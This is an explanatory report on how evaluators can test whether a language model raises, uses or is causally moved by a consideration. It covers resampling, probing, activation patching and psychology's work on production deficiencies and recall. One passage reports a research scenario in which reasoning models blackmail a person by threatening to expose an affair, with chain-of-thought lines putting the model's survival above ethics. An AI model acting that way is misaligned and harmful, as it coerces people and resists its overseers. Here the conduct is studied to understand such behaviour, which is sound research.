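# Availability, Ability and Counterfactual Contribution: Testing What a Language Model Actually Considers

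## Three questions about what a model considers

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Most tests score the model's answers. It is harder to establish whether the model took account of a particular *consideration*, meaning a fact, reason, rule or possibility that bears on what it should answer or do. Evaluators want to know this about moral interests, facts that a user forgot to mention, and the possibility that the conversation is a test. They can measure three different things when they ask whether a model considers something.

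A user asks a language model to plan a Tuesday in Paris for their parents, who love museums. The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays, but the user doesn't mention this, and a plan that starts there would fail at the first stop. Does the model bring up the closure on its own? Does the plan improve if someone tells the model about it? And when the model does bring it up, would the plan have been different otherwise?

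The answers are the consideration's *availability*, the model's *ability* to use it, and the consideration's *counterfactual contribution*. Each is a count over many runs, and none requires deciding whether a model deliberates the way a person does.

### The three quantities

Availability is the probability that the model raises the consideration under a *neutral prompt*, which states the task without naming or hinting at the consideration. The Paris request would stop being neutral if the user added "and mind the opening hours", because that points the model to the consideration.

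It has to be a probability because models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different text each time. Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and that the answer builds on. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading a single chain of thought is inadequate because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains, and the reader has seen only one. So the evaluator runs the neutral prompt many times and counts the runs in which the model mentions the closing day, in either the chain of thought or the plan. Such an explicit mention is called a *verbalization*. The count misses anything that influences the plan but is never verbalized.

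*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in models that take images, uses "available" in a different sense. There, a fact is available if the model reports it correctly when asked directly. Qwen3.5-9B did so for 100 of 160 sequences, then failed on 50 of those 100 when a task required the same fact but didn't ask for it. Because a direct question names the consideration, the result of 100 in 160 doesn't show how often the model would bring up the fact unprompted.

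Ability is how well the model uses the consideration once somebody supplies it. It equals the share of outputs that are appropriate when the prompt includes the consideration, minus the share that are appropriate when the prompt includes a *matched filler* instead, an irrelevant addition of the same length, form and position. For example, if the evaluator adds "The Louvre closes on Tuesdays" to the end of the request, the matched filler might be "The Seine flows through Rouen."

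This care is needed because irrelevant text can itself change a model's accuracy. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to about 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions from adding meaningless tokens such as spaces, line breaks and full stops. The gain depended on the model, the token and the number of tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised accuracy when it was placed between the question and the answer, but had no effect when it was placed before the question. Some filler does harm. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced one model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero.

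*Think Fast* (2026), however, appended counting sequences of up to 1,000 numbers to questions for frontier models and found practically no effect across its benchmarks as a whole, although a second copy of the question helped some models a little. The correction for one added sentence in a current model will therefore probably be small, and another batch of runs would settle whether it is.

Counterfactual contribution is how much the distribution of outputs changes when the evaluator removes the consideration and has the model regenerate everything after it. If a chain of thought mentions the closing day and continues "so we start at the Musée d'Orsay instead", deleting only the mention removes almost nothing, because the continuation still reflects it. The evaluator therefore uses *resampling*, in which the model generates again from the chosen point many times. The evaluator then compares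 the outcomes with and without the consideration.

When outputs are either right or wrong, the comparison is a difference between two percentages. With more than two kinds of outcome, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. *Thought Anchors* (2025) defines the importance of a sentence this way. KL divergence is never negative, so it can show that outputs changed but not whether they improved.

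### A hundred runs

Suppose an evaluator runs the Paris request 100 times and marks a plan correct if it keeps the parents away from the Louvre that day. The counts below are invented to make the arithmetic easy. A real test would need more runs and a check on the marking.

| Condition | Runs | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, model raises the closing day | 20 | 18 |
| Neutral prompt, model does not raise it | 80 | 12 |
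| Closing day supplied in the prompt | 100 | 90 |
| The first 20 runs again, mention removed and the rest regenerated | 20 | 8 |

Availability is 20 in 100, or 20%.

The model is right in 90 of 100 runs when the prompt supplies the closing day, compared with 30 of 100 under the neutral prompt. This 60-point gain is uncorrected because the baseline is the bare request. If the sentence about the Seine had by itself produced 33 right plans, the corrected ability figure would be 57.

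To measure contribution, we need only compare the 20 runs that contain a mention with the same runs regenerated without it. The model is right in 18 of them (90%) with the mention and 8 (40%) without it, so the mention raises accuracy in these runs by 50 percentage points. Because they make up a fifth of all runs, its overall contribution is 20% × 50 = 10 points. Counting directly gives the same result, since the total number of right plans falls from 30 to 20, with 8 from the regenerated runs and 12 from the untouched ones.

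To save time, an evaluator might skip the regeneration and compare the runs that mention the closing day (90% right) with the runs that don't (15% right). The difference is 75 points, which overstates the true effect of 50 because the runs with a mention are not a random sample. Even without the mention, those 20 runs come out right 40% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. Perhaps the model was already working through practical details in them, such as tickets and travel times, and the closing day came up along the way.

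An evaluator who measures one of the three cannot infer the others, apart from one limit. Suppose availability stays at 20%. The supplied runs might have produced only 30 right plans, as would happen if the model put the closing day in a footnote but still began the itinerary at the Louvre. Supplying the closing day would then have gained nothing. The regenerated runs might have produced 18 right plans again, which would mean that the mention made no difference to the total. Or the model might never raise the closing day and still produce 90 right plans once told. The one limit is that removing mentions from 20 runs can change at most 20 outcomes, so a mention's overall contribution can never exceed its availability.

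*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) documents a gap between what models produce unprompted and what they can produce. It tested three models on ten story and problem-solving scenarios, looking for "non-causal" solutions such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. None of the 300 responses contained one. When explicitly asked for such solutions in a follow-up, GPT-5.2 Instant produced them in 25 of 30 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24. The follow-up was not preregistered, and asking for a kind of content is a stronger push than supplying a fact and leaving the model to use it. Still, no one could have predicted these success rates of 80 to 87% from the 300 original responses alone.

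### Three ways to take a consideration away

"Remove the consideration" can mean three different operations.

*Fact removal* edits the prompt so that the consideration no longer applies. The evaluator changes Tuesday to Thursday, which changes the correct answer because the Louvre is now a good suggestion. This tests whether the output tracks the fact. If the model sends the parents to the Louvre as often on Tuesday as on Thursday, the closing day has no net effect on that choice, however often it appears in the chain of thought. However, one edit can alter several things at once, since another museum may be closed on Thursday. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) uses edits of this kind, masking or contradicting single facts in a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

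*Mention removal* deletes or replaces the statement in the model's reasoning while the fact stays true. It is still Tuesday and the Louvre is still closed, so the correct answer is the same. This shows whether writing the consideration down affected what followed.

Models complicate this by writing the same thing again two sentences later. *Thought Anchors* partly addresses the problem by counting only resampled sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Macar and colleagues go further by intervening repeatedly until the content stops reappearing. They call the number of interventions the content's *resilience*, and compute importance only from continuations in which nothing similar reappears. In the Paris example, some of the 8 right plans might come from runs where the model mentioned the closing day again, in which case the 50-point effect would be an underestimate.

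Their main case shows how much a model's stated reason can differ from the one that drives its behaviour. In a test scenario in which models blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair, the chains of thought contain sentences that read like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers took 20 chains ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times per sentence. Self-preservation sentences disappeared after roughly one to four interventions, and their complete absence shifted the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. By comparison, the fall from 18 right plans to 8 in the Paris example is a divergence of about 0.75 (with natural logarithms). This is strong evidence that the sentences had little effect, but weaker evidence that self-preservation itself had little effect, since a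 tendency inside the model could shape the outcome even if no sentence states it.

An evaluator who edits a model's reasoning by hand may be measuring how readily the model ignores text it didn't generate. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written or taken from other chains of reasoning, the effects on blackmail clustered near zero. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail completely. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that deleting a single step can change little because the chain repeats itself.

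*Internal removal* tries to weaken or erase the signal for one consideration by altering the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. All the text stays the same. This method tests whether information inside the model affects the output, including information the model never puts into words.

First the evaluator has to find the signal, usually with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from the model's activations. The evaluator trains it on activations from many requests, labeled by whether the museum in question is open, and tests whether it can label new ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside models), stresses that a successful probe proves little. The information may be left over from earlier processing,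 and later layers may never use it. A sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns in noise, so the survey recommends training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the gap directly by splitting activations into separate features and disabling some of them. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than disabling an equal number that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features a probe reads therefore do not cause the behaviour that the probe predicts.

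One way to turn a probe into a removal is *amnesic probing*. If h is the activation and w is the direction along which the probe reads the information, the evaluator replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts exactly the part of h that lies along w. The model then carries on from h′. A marked change in the output is evidence that the erased information contributed. No change is hard to interpret, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The erasure itself may also be incomplete, or may damage neighbouring concepts.

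*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one word with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough of the relevant information to change the outcome. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes copying to see what restores a behaviour from copying to see what breaks it. For the museum request, copying from the Thursday run into the Tuesday run removes the consideration, and copying in the other direction supplies it without adding any text to the prompt. Probing and patching require access to a model's activations,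 which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

### What "can" means

Now suppose the evaluator supplies the closing day and the plans don't improve. Does this show that the model can't use the information?

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old analysis from the philosophy of action, which says that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions (prompt wording, sampling method and so on) in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". The quotation marks are theirs, and the word doesn't imply that the model has a will. An output counts as an attempt at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task.

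They make this testable with two kinds of change to the prompt. Changes relevant to the task should alter the output, and irrelevant ones should not. Their example is a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 changes the answer, and rewording the question does not. But if the prompt began "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer stays at 57 whatever the numbers are, so the correct answer is not evidence that the model added them.

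The 12 right plans among the 80 that never mentioned the closing day should be tested this way. If the closing day affected these plans, changing Tuesday to Thursday should bring the Louvre back into some of them, while changing "parents" to "aunt and uncle" should not affect the choice of museum. If the model left out the Louvre on Tuesday only because it happened to favour smaller museums, it would leave it out on Thursday too. The Tuesday plan would then be right by coincidence, and the evaluator should not credit it to any handling of closing days.

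The account has limitations, some of which Harding and Sharadin concede. A purely behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the prompt is arguably relevant. Their procedure also discards outputs that were not attempts, and if it discards most outputs, the rest support only a narrow claim. Finally, it is harder to show that a model cannot do something than that it can, because one good set of conditions is enough to show that it can, while "cannot" covers every set of conditions, including prompts nobody has thought of yet.

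A model may therefore fail a test because of how the test is designed, even if it has the ability being tested. Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for difficulties in a task that are unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a child may fail because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the effects of task demands in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). On analogies and trick word problems, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose among fixed options. On word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question about language with directly reading the probabilities it assigns.

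The more demanding format generally gave worse results, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. The interaction with size was statistically significant in three of the four domains, but not for the trick problems, and the Pythia family of models showed hardly any trend. The same pattern appeared over time in a 7-billion-parameter model tested throughout training, where the easier format revealed the ability earlier on both tasks tracked. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already concluded that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge.

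These models are small by current standards, and the trend in the data suggests that the problem shrinks with scale. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists prompt format, context length and output constraints among the things that can lower a model's performance without affecting its underlying competence. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), tests of what models tend to do have the opposite fault, because they mix up tendency with capability when the situations vary in difficulty.

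For the Paris request, an evaluator who requires a timed itinerary in a strict data format is testing formatting as well as the model's ability to use the closing day. A fairer test of ability is to show the model two finished plans, one with the Louvre and one without, and ask which is better. That comparison wouldn't work as a test of availability, because two plans that differ only in the Louvre draw the model's attention to it.

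## Psychology's version of the problem: able to use a strategy but not using it

Psychologists ran most of these tests on children in the 1960s. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967), in *Spontaneous and Induced Verbal Rehearsal in a Recall Task*, asked first-graders to remember a series of pictures. Some of the children rehearsed, repeating the names to themselves while they waited to answer, and they remembered more than the rest. With only brief instruction, the other children rehearsed too, and their recall rose to about the level of the spontaneous rehearsers. When the researchers later let them choose whether to rehearse, more than half stopped.

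The share of children who rehearse unprompted measures the strategy's availability, and the improvement after instruction measures ability. The share who still rehearse once the instruction is withdrawn measures availability again. The result suggests that children who used a strategy successfully a few minutes earlier may not use it next time.

Psychologists call this pattern a *production deficiency*. The child doesn't come up with the strategy at the right moment, but benefits from it when someone suggests it. A child with a *mediation deficiency* does produce the strategy at the right moment but, according to the hypothesis stated in *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children*, is less able than an older child to use it. Both children score low on a recall test, but telling them to rehearse helps only the child with the production deficiency. In the Paris example, a model with a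 production deficiency never mentions that the Louvre is closed, while a model with a mediation deficiency mentions it and starts the itinerary there anyway.

How many children rehearse unprompted depends a good deal on the sample. Young children rarely rehearsed aloud in an experiment by Flavell, Beach and Chinsky (1966), but when Elliott and colleagues (2021) had 17 laboratories repeat it, substantial proportions of the 5- and 6-year-olds did so at least some of the time. In both studies, the children who rehearsed recalled more, but they may have better memories anyway. Comparing Paris plans that mention the closing day with plans that don't has the same weakness. Keeney and colleagues had a better test of whether rehearsal helps, because they got the non-rehearsers to rehearse.

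### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on adults use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys only the tumour. People seldom think of this. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects did, both after prompting.

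Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had students read a story with the same structure as the puzzle before they tried to solve it. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it. He splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The table shows the share of students in three of the experiments who found the converging-rays solution, including incomplete versions.

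| What the students had | Students | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story to reread at will, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Story memorised along with two irrelevant ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Same three stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Story memorised on its own, before the hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same students, by the end, after the hint | 37 | 76% |

The cleanest comparison is between the fourth row and the third. Gick and Holyoak assigned students to these two groups at random, and both groups had learned the story equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The hint was only that one of the stories might help. It didn't identify the story or explain how a fortress resembles a tumour. Nearly all the students with the hint could find the right story and apply it, so the others probably failed because it never occurred to them that a story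 from a memory test was relevant to a medical puzzle. Twelve of the 15 students without the hint said so afterwards. Three of the 15 did solve the puzzle, but two of them gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one noticed the analogy unaided.

The groups were small, but the effect is large, and Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), researchers have often compared results with and without a hint to study how people retrieve relevant problems from memory. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise the 1980 experiments and a 1983 follow-up as showing that about 10% of people solve the puzzle without a story, about 30% solve it with one, and roughly another 50% solve it after the hint. The 30% figure is the least settled. In the 1980 experiments, it was 20% when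 students had memorised two other stories and 43% when they hadn't, although the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

Gick and Holyoak also ran a control similar to a matched filler. Ten students went through the same procedure with an irrelevant story about twins who cheat in a race. One solved the puzzle before reading the story. None of the other nine solved it afterwards, even when they were told to use the story. So without the right story, neither a break from the puzzle nor the hint seems to have produced the solution.

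A hint of this kind is weaker than supplying the consideration, much like adding "and mind the opening hours" to the Paris request. Someone who fails after the hint might not have recalled the story, or might have recalled it but been unable to apply it. The hint may also do more than draw attention to the story. Gick and Holyoak point out that with only three candidates, students could have tried each in turn, which nobody can do with everything they have ever read. They also suggest that students may have remembered the story in too much detail because they had memorised its wording, and that the hint led them to think about it more abstractly.

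Another of their stories shows why success after a hint can be misleading. In this version, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching medical solution is to cut a path to the tumour, but the puzzle rules out operating. Eight of the 10 students who read the tunnel story still proposed an operation of this kind, compared with 43% of students in the other groups. Some had doubts about it, and the instructions asked for every idea that came to mind. Even so, an evaluator who supplies only helpful considerations can't tell whether a person or model is using them well or just following the latest suggestion.

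Giving people one idea can also keep them from proposing others. Of the students without a story, 28% proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those with the fortress story. The average number of proposals other than converging rays fell from 2.12 to 1.17. This is harmless here because converging rays are the better answer, but a score that counts only the expected answer wouldn't reflect the loss.

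### Noticing, caring and being able

The hint experiments leave out a common situation in everyday life, in which people notice that something calls for more thought but don't bother. Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, divide good thinking into three parts. *Sensitivity* is noticing an occasion to think in a certain way, *inclination* is the tendency to follow it up, and *ability* is being able to do the thinking. Inclination can come from habit or policy as well as motivation. *Intelligence in the Wild*, a later article from the same research group, argues that sensitivity and inclination matter most in everyday situations, where people don't have a carefully framed test to show them which intellectual task to attempt.

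Perkins, Tishman and colleagues separated the three parts by giving students more help at each step. The students read short stories in which somebody reasons badly, for example by deciding after considering only one option. First, the students said what they thought of the reasoning. Then the researchers pointed to the weak passage and asked whether anything was wrong with it. Finally, the researchers told the students what was missing and asked them to provide it, for instance by listing other options.

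If a student misses the flaw at first but objects once somebody points to the passage, the problem was sensitivity. If the student sees nothing worth pursuing in the passage but can list plenty of options when asked, the problem was inclination. A student who can't list any options even when asked lacks the ability. Sensitivity was the main limit, since students missed flaws that they could deal with well once somebody pointed them out.

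Pointing at a passage suggests that something is wrong with it, so anyone who borrows this design should also point at some sound passages and count how often people object to them.

Inclination doesn't match any one of the three quantities for language models. Availability doesn't capture it, because inclination matters only after a consideration has been raised. An ability test that supplies a fact and leaves the model to use it mixes inclination with ability. A model that mentions the Louvre's closing day in a footnote but still starts the plan there may be unable to rearrange the day, or it may be able to but not do so. To tell which, the evaluator can add a condition that states the fact and also asks for a plan that works around it. If the plans are good only with the explicit request, the problem is inclination. As with Harding and Sharadin's "tries", the word "inclination" doesn't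 imply that the model has a will.

The reason is less clear for the children who stopped rehearsing. They had just done it, so ability wasn't the problem. On the later trials, they may not have thought of rehearsing, or they may have thought of it but not wanted to make the effort. One way to find out would have been to ask them at that point whether anything might help them remember.

### Taking a thought away

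None of these experiments removed a thought that somebody was already using. Keeney and colleagues withdrew the instruction to rehearse, and the children then decided whether to continue. Gick and Holyoak compared students who had read the fortress story with students who hadn't. Their comparison shows that the story made a solution far more likely, but not whether a particular student who mentioned the story got the solution from it.

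In an experiment where students thought aloud, one student proposed converging rays and said he had remembered an advertisement about repairing expensive lightbulbs. The company aimed lasers at the broken filament from all sides, fusing it without damaging the glass. When the experimenter asked about the fortress story, he could also explain how the fortress corresponded to the tumour and the army to the rays. Gick and Holyoak concluded that they couldn't tell whether the advertisement or the story had triggered the solution. More generally, when students mentioned parallels between the story and the puzzle, the parallels might have led them to the answer or been a justification added afterwards.

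Conversely, something can affect people without appearing in their account of what they considered. Gick and Holyoak describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two strings that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter set one string swinging by brushing against it, seemingly by accident. This hint was very effective in getting people to attach a weight to a string and swing it like a pendulum, yet they rarely reported using it.

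A researcher could remove rehearsal by having spontaneous rehearsers repeat an irrelevant word aloud while they wait, which would stop them from repeating the names of the pictures, and then measure how far their recall falls. The extra task might itself be distracting, so non-rehearsers would need to do it too, to show how much of the fall comes from distraction. There is no equivalent for an insight such as the converging rays, because a researcher can't delete the fortress from a student's mind halfway through and have the same student continue from there. Mention removal and resampling make this possible with a language model.

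### Two meanings of "available"

Memory research uses "available" in almost the opposite sense from this report. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) call a word *available* if it is stored in memory and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Koriat (2000) later used the terms the same way, writing that far more information is available in memory than is accessible at any moment. Their "accessibility" is therefore closer to what this report calls availability, and their "availability" refers to storage, which none of the three tests measures directly.

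Their experiment shows how much the two can differ. Tulving and Pearlstone played lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school pupils and analysed the answers of 929 of them. Each list was arranged by category, with one, two or four words per category, so a pupil might hear "substances for flavoring food" followed by "cinnamon" and "pepper". Half the pupils then wrote down the words on blank lines, while the other half did so with the category names in front of them. Both groups had heard the same lists under the same conditions, so any difference in recall had to come from retrieval.

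The difference was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Pupils given the category names recalled 19.8 more words than pupils without them (about 35 versus about 16, or 126% more). For the 12-word list with only three categories, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

Category names also make guessing easier, and Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much this could have inflated the scores. On a 24-word list where cues had a fairly small effect, pupils with cues wrote 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than pupils without. Tulving and Pearlstone used data on which words people think of when they hear a category name to estimate that only about 0.16 of those extra words should have been right by luck. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

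The cues helped pupils remember categories, but not the words within them. Across the lists with two or four words per category, pupils recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all, with or without cues. Without cues, then, pupils mostly missed whole categories. Something similar could happen with the Paris plan, where a model that never gets to practical details would miss the closing day, the ticket bookings and the transport strike.

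Even without cues, however, these pupils knew they were supposed to recall words from the list. A neutral prompt gives less help, because it contains no hint that there is anything to remember. Recalling something on request also isn't the same as using it, since a student could recite the whole fortress story and still not solve the tumour problem.

The order of testing matters too. After the first test, Tulving and Pearlstone gave everyone the category names and tested them again. The pupils who had started without cues improved on eight of the nine lists, but still scored lower on all nine than those who had cues from the start. The researchers set these scores aside because the first test might have changed what the pupils still remembered. An evaluator can avoid this problem with a language model by running each condition in a fresh conversation, so that nothing from the neutral prompt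 carries over.

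## Facts a model stores but fails to recall

Tulving and Pearlstone had played the words to their pupils, so they knew which words each pupil could have stored. An evaluator rarely knows this about a language model. Suppose a model can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. It may never have learned that the band was Oasis, or it may have learned this but fail to recall it when asked. More training data might fix the first problem but not the second.

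Single facts are the simplest considerations to test, because the answer is either right or wrong. However, a direct question points the model to the fact, so the recall rates below are probably higher than the rates at which models would bring up the same facts without being asked.

### Stored or never learned

One way to test whether a model has stored a fact is to give it the text in which the fact probably appeared during training. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. They gave the model the start of the article up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a direct question. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model gets it right in more than half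 of eight attempts at either task. The researchers switched off *thinking*, their term for reasoning before the answer, so that the model couldn't work out the fact from other facts.

For a fact to count as *known*, the model must answer four questions without the article, again getting each right more than half the time. The answer is the bassist for two of the questions and the band for the other two. A fact is encoded but not directly recallable if the model passes the encoding test but fails at least one of these four questions with thinking off.

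The table gives results for four of the 13 models, as percentages of facts. It leaves out the facts (under 1% in these models) that a model didn't encode but could answer with thinking.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
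| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The smallest model mostly lacks the facts, while GPT-5 has nearly all of them but can't directly recall about a third. Part of that third reflects how the terms are defined rather than lost access. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an 80% chance of passing any task, and the tasks were independent, it would "encode" 96% of facts and "know" only 41%. Real tasks about the same fact aren't independent, so the actual distortion is smaller.

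The gain from thinking is safer evidence, because the same four questions are used with and without thinking. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. If thinking mainly worked by deducing answers, it should help with both kinds. Calderon and colleagues concede that this isn't conclusive, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. But each question requires only one fact, so there is little to deduce.

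Reversed questions also suggest that models store facts they fail to recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from four options, so the models seem to store links, such as the one between a band and its bassist, in both directions.

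### Supplying the first token

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom et al., 2026) tested an equivalent cue on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters.

They asked each model questions from three English collections of trivia and web searches, with no sources to consult, and generated its answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. Another model marked the answers. On a sample of 200, its marks matched an author's 93% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong. The main results exclude questions with one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer. This left 12,253 questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 4,628 of them wrong.

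The researchers then ran the same prompts again, starting the reply with the first token of the correct answer. This cue corrected 46.3% of the 8B model's failures. The 70B model had fewer failures (3,058), but the cue corrected almost the same share, 46.7%. It also made about 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. In every model except the three weakest, the cue corrected between 40% and 50% of failures.

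To find out whether these were failures of recall, Sok and colleagues had both Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. They separated the failures where at least one attempt succeeded from those where none did.

| Model | Correct in 16 reasoning attempts | Failures | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | At least once | 2,745 | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Never | 1,883 | 26.6% |
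| Llama 3.1 70B | At least once | 1,442 | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Never | 1,616 | 33.8% |

The cue and the model's own reasoning thus tend to fix the same failures, which Sok and colleagues take as a sign that the cue works on encoded facts. They attribute their 16-attempt criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but the original criterion is different. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with thinking off and the source text provided, and they require a majority of correct answers, whereas Sok and colleagues require only one correct answer in 16 attempts.

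One success in 16 can be a lucky guess, especially if the question has few plausible answers. A first token also helps most on such questions, so some of the difference in the table may reflect how easy the questions are to guess. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models produced far fewer correct answers in 16 attempts without reasoning than in 16 attempts with it.

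### Recall or a good guess?

The cue is part of the answer, so someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may say Paris without having known it. How much the cue reveals depends on how the model divides text into tokens. In the Llama models, the first token of an English answer averages about three characters, and longer first tokens produce larger gains. Even a single-character token produces a gain, but in Russian, where the first token is often a single character, the gains are among the smallest of the seven languages tested.

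Several of the controls rule out only simpler explanations. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by an average of 22.7 percentage points. A plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models. The opening "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference to the 8B model's accuracy. So starting the model's reply for it isn't enough to raise accuracy. But a model that was only guessing would give the same results, because a wrong first token steers it away from the right answer and a generic opening doesn't narrow down the possible answers.

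The *crossed cue* controls for guessing. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places, and ran each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. A question about an Olympic host city might get "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in the other. The researchers compared the two runs only where the model had originally given both tokens a similar probability. They also used only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates, because that is where a cue is most likely to work purely as a clue.

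If the model uses the cue only to narrow the options, it should continue both starts with equal confidence. The researchers measured confidence as the average entropy of the continuation, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Each token was the correct cue for one question and the wrong cue for another, so tokens that are always easy to continue couldn't bias the result.

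Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its original answer about as often when given the wrong start (78% of questions) as when given the correct one (74%), so a changed answer doesn't indicate recall. But the model continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one on 66.7% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The corresponding figures were 65.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, 64.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 60.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

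This is good evidence that the models have stored something about at least some of these questions beyond what the cue reveals, but it doesn't show that they have stored most of the answers. If the 8B model always favoured the correct start when it had stored the fact, and otherwise favoured either start equally often, a rate of 66.7% would mean that it had stored the fact for only a third of the questions.

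The partner's token may also fit the question badly for general reasons, for example if it begins a Japanese name and the question is about a French painter. Pairing by narrower types, such as city with city, only slightly reduced the share of pairs that favoured the correct cues, from 72.2% to 68.8%. Still, the control gives an average over many questions, so it can't identify which corrected answers were guesses.

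A model may answer correctly when given the right start but fail to find that start on its own. For each question, Sok and colleagues had the 8B model continue from 36 different starts, one for each letter and digit. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of all questions. But when the researchers picked the answer the model gave the highest probability, accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, because the model usually favored the wrong start it would have chosen anyway. An ability score that depends on a cue from the answer key is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will do without one.

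### Reasoning as a cue the model writes itself

Reasoning can supply recall cues without access to the correct answer. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gets the tenth king of Nepal wrong with reasoning off, but gets him right with reasoning on, when it lists the kings in order. The list may have helped the model recall the name, much as category names helped Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils, but it also contained the answer.

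To deal with this leak, the researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and deleted any that linked the question to either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. Then they gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning turned off. The model correctly named the tenth king when given the other nine, but named the seventh when given meaningless text of about the same length.

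The recalled facts worked clearly better than this matched filler on both question sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. In a stricter version, the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the answer, and the advantage shrank but was still considerable.

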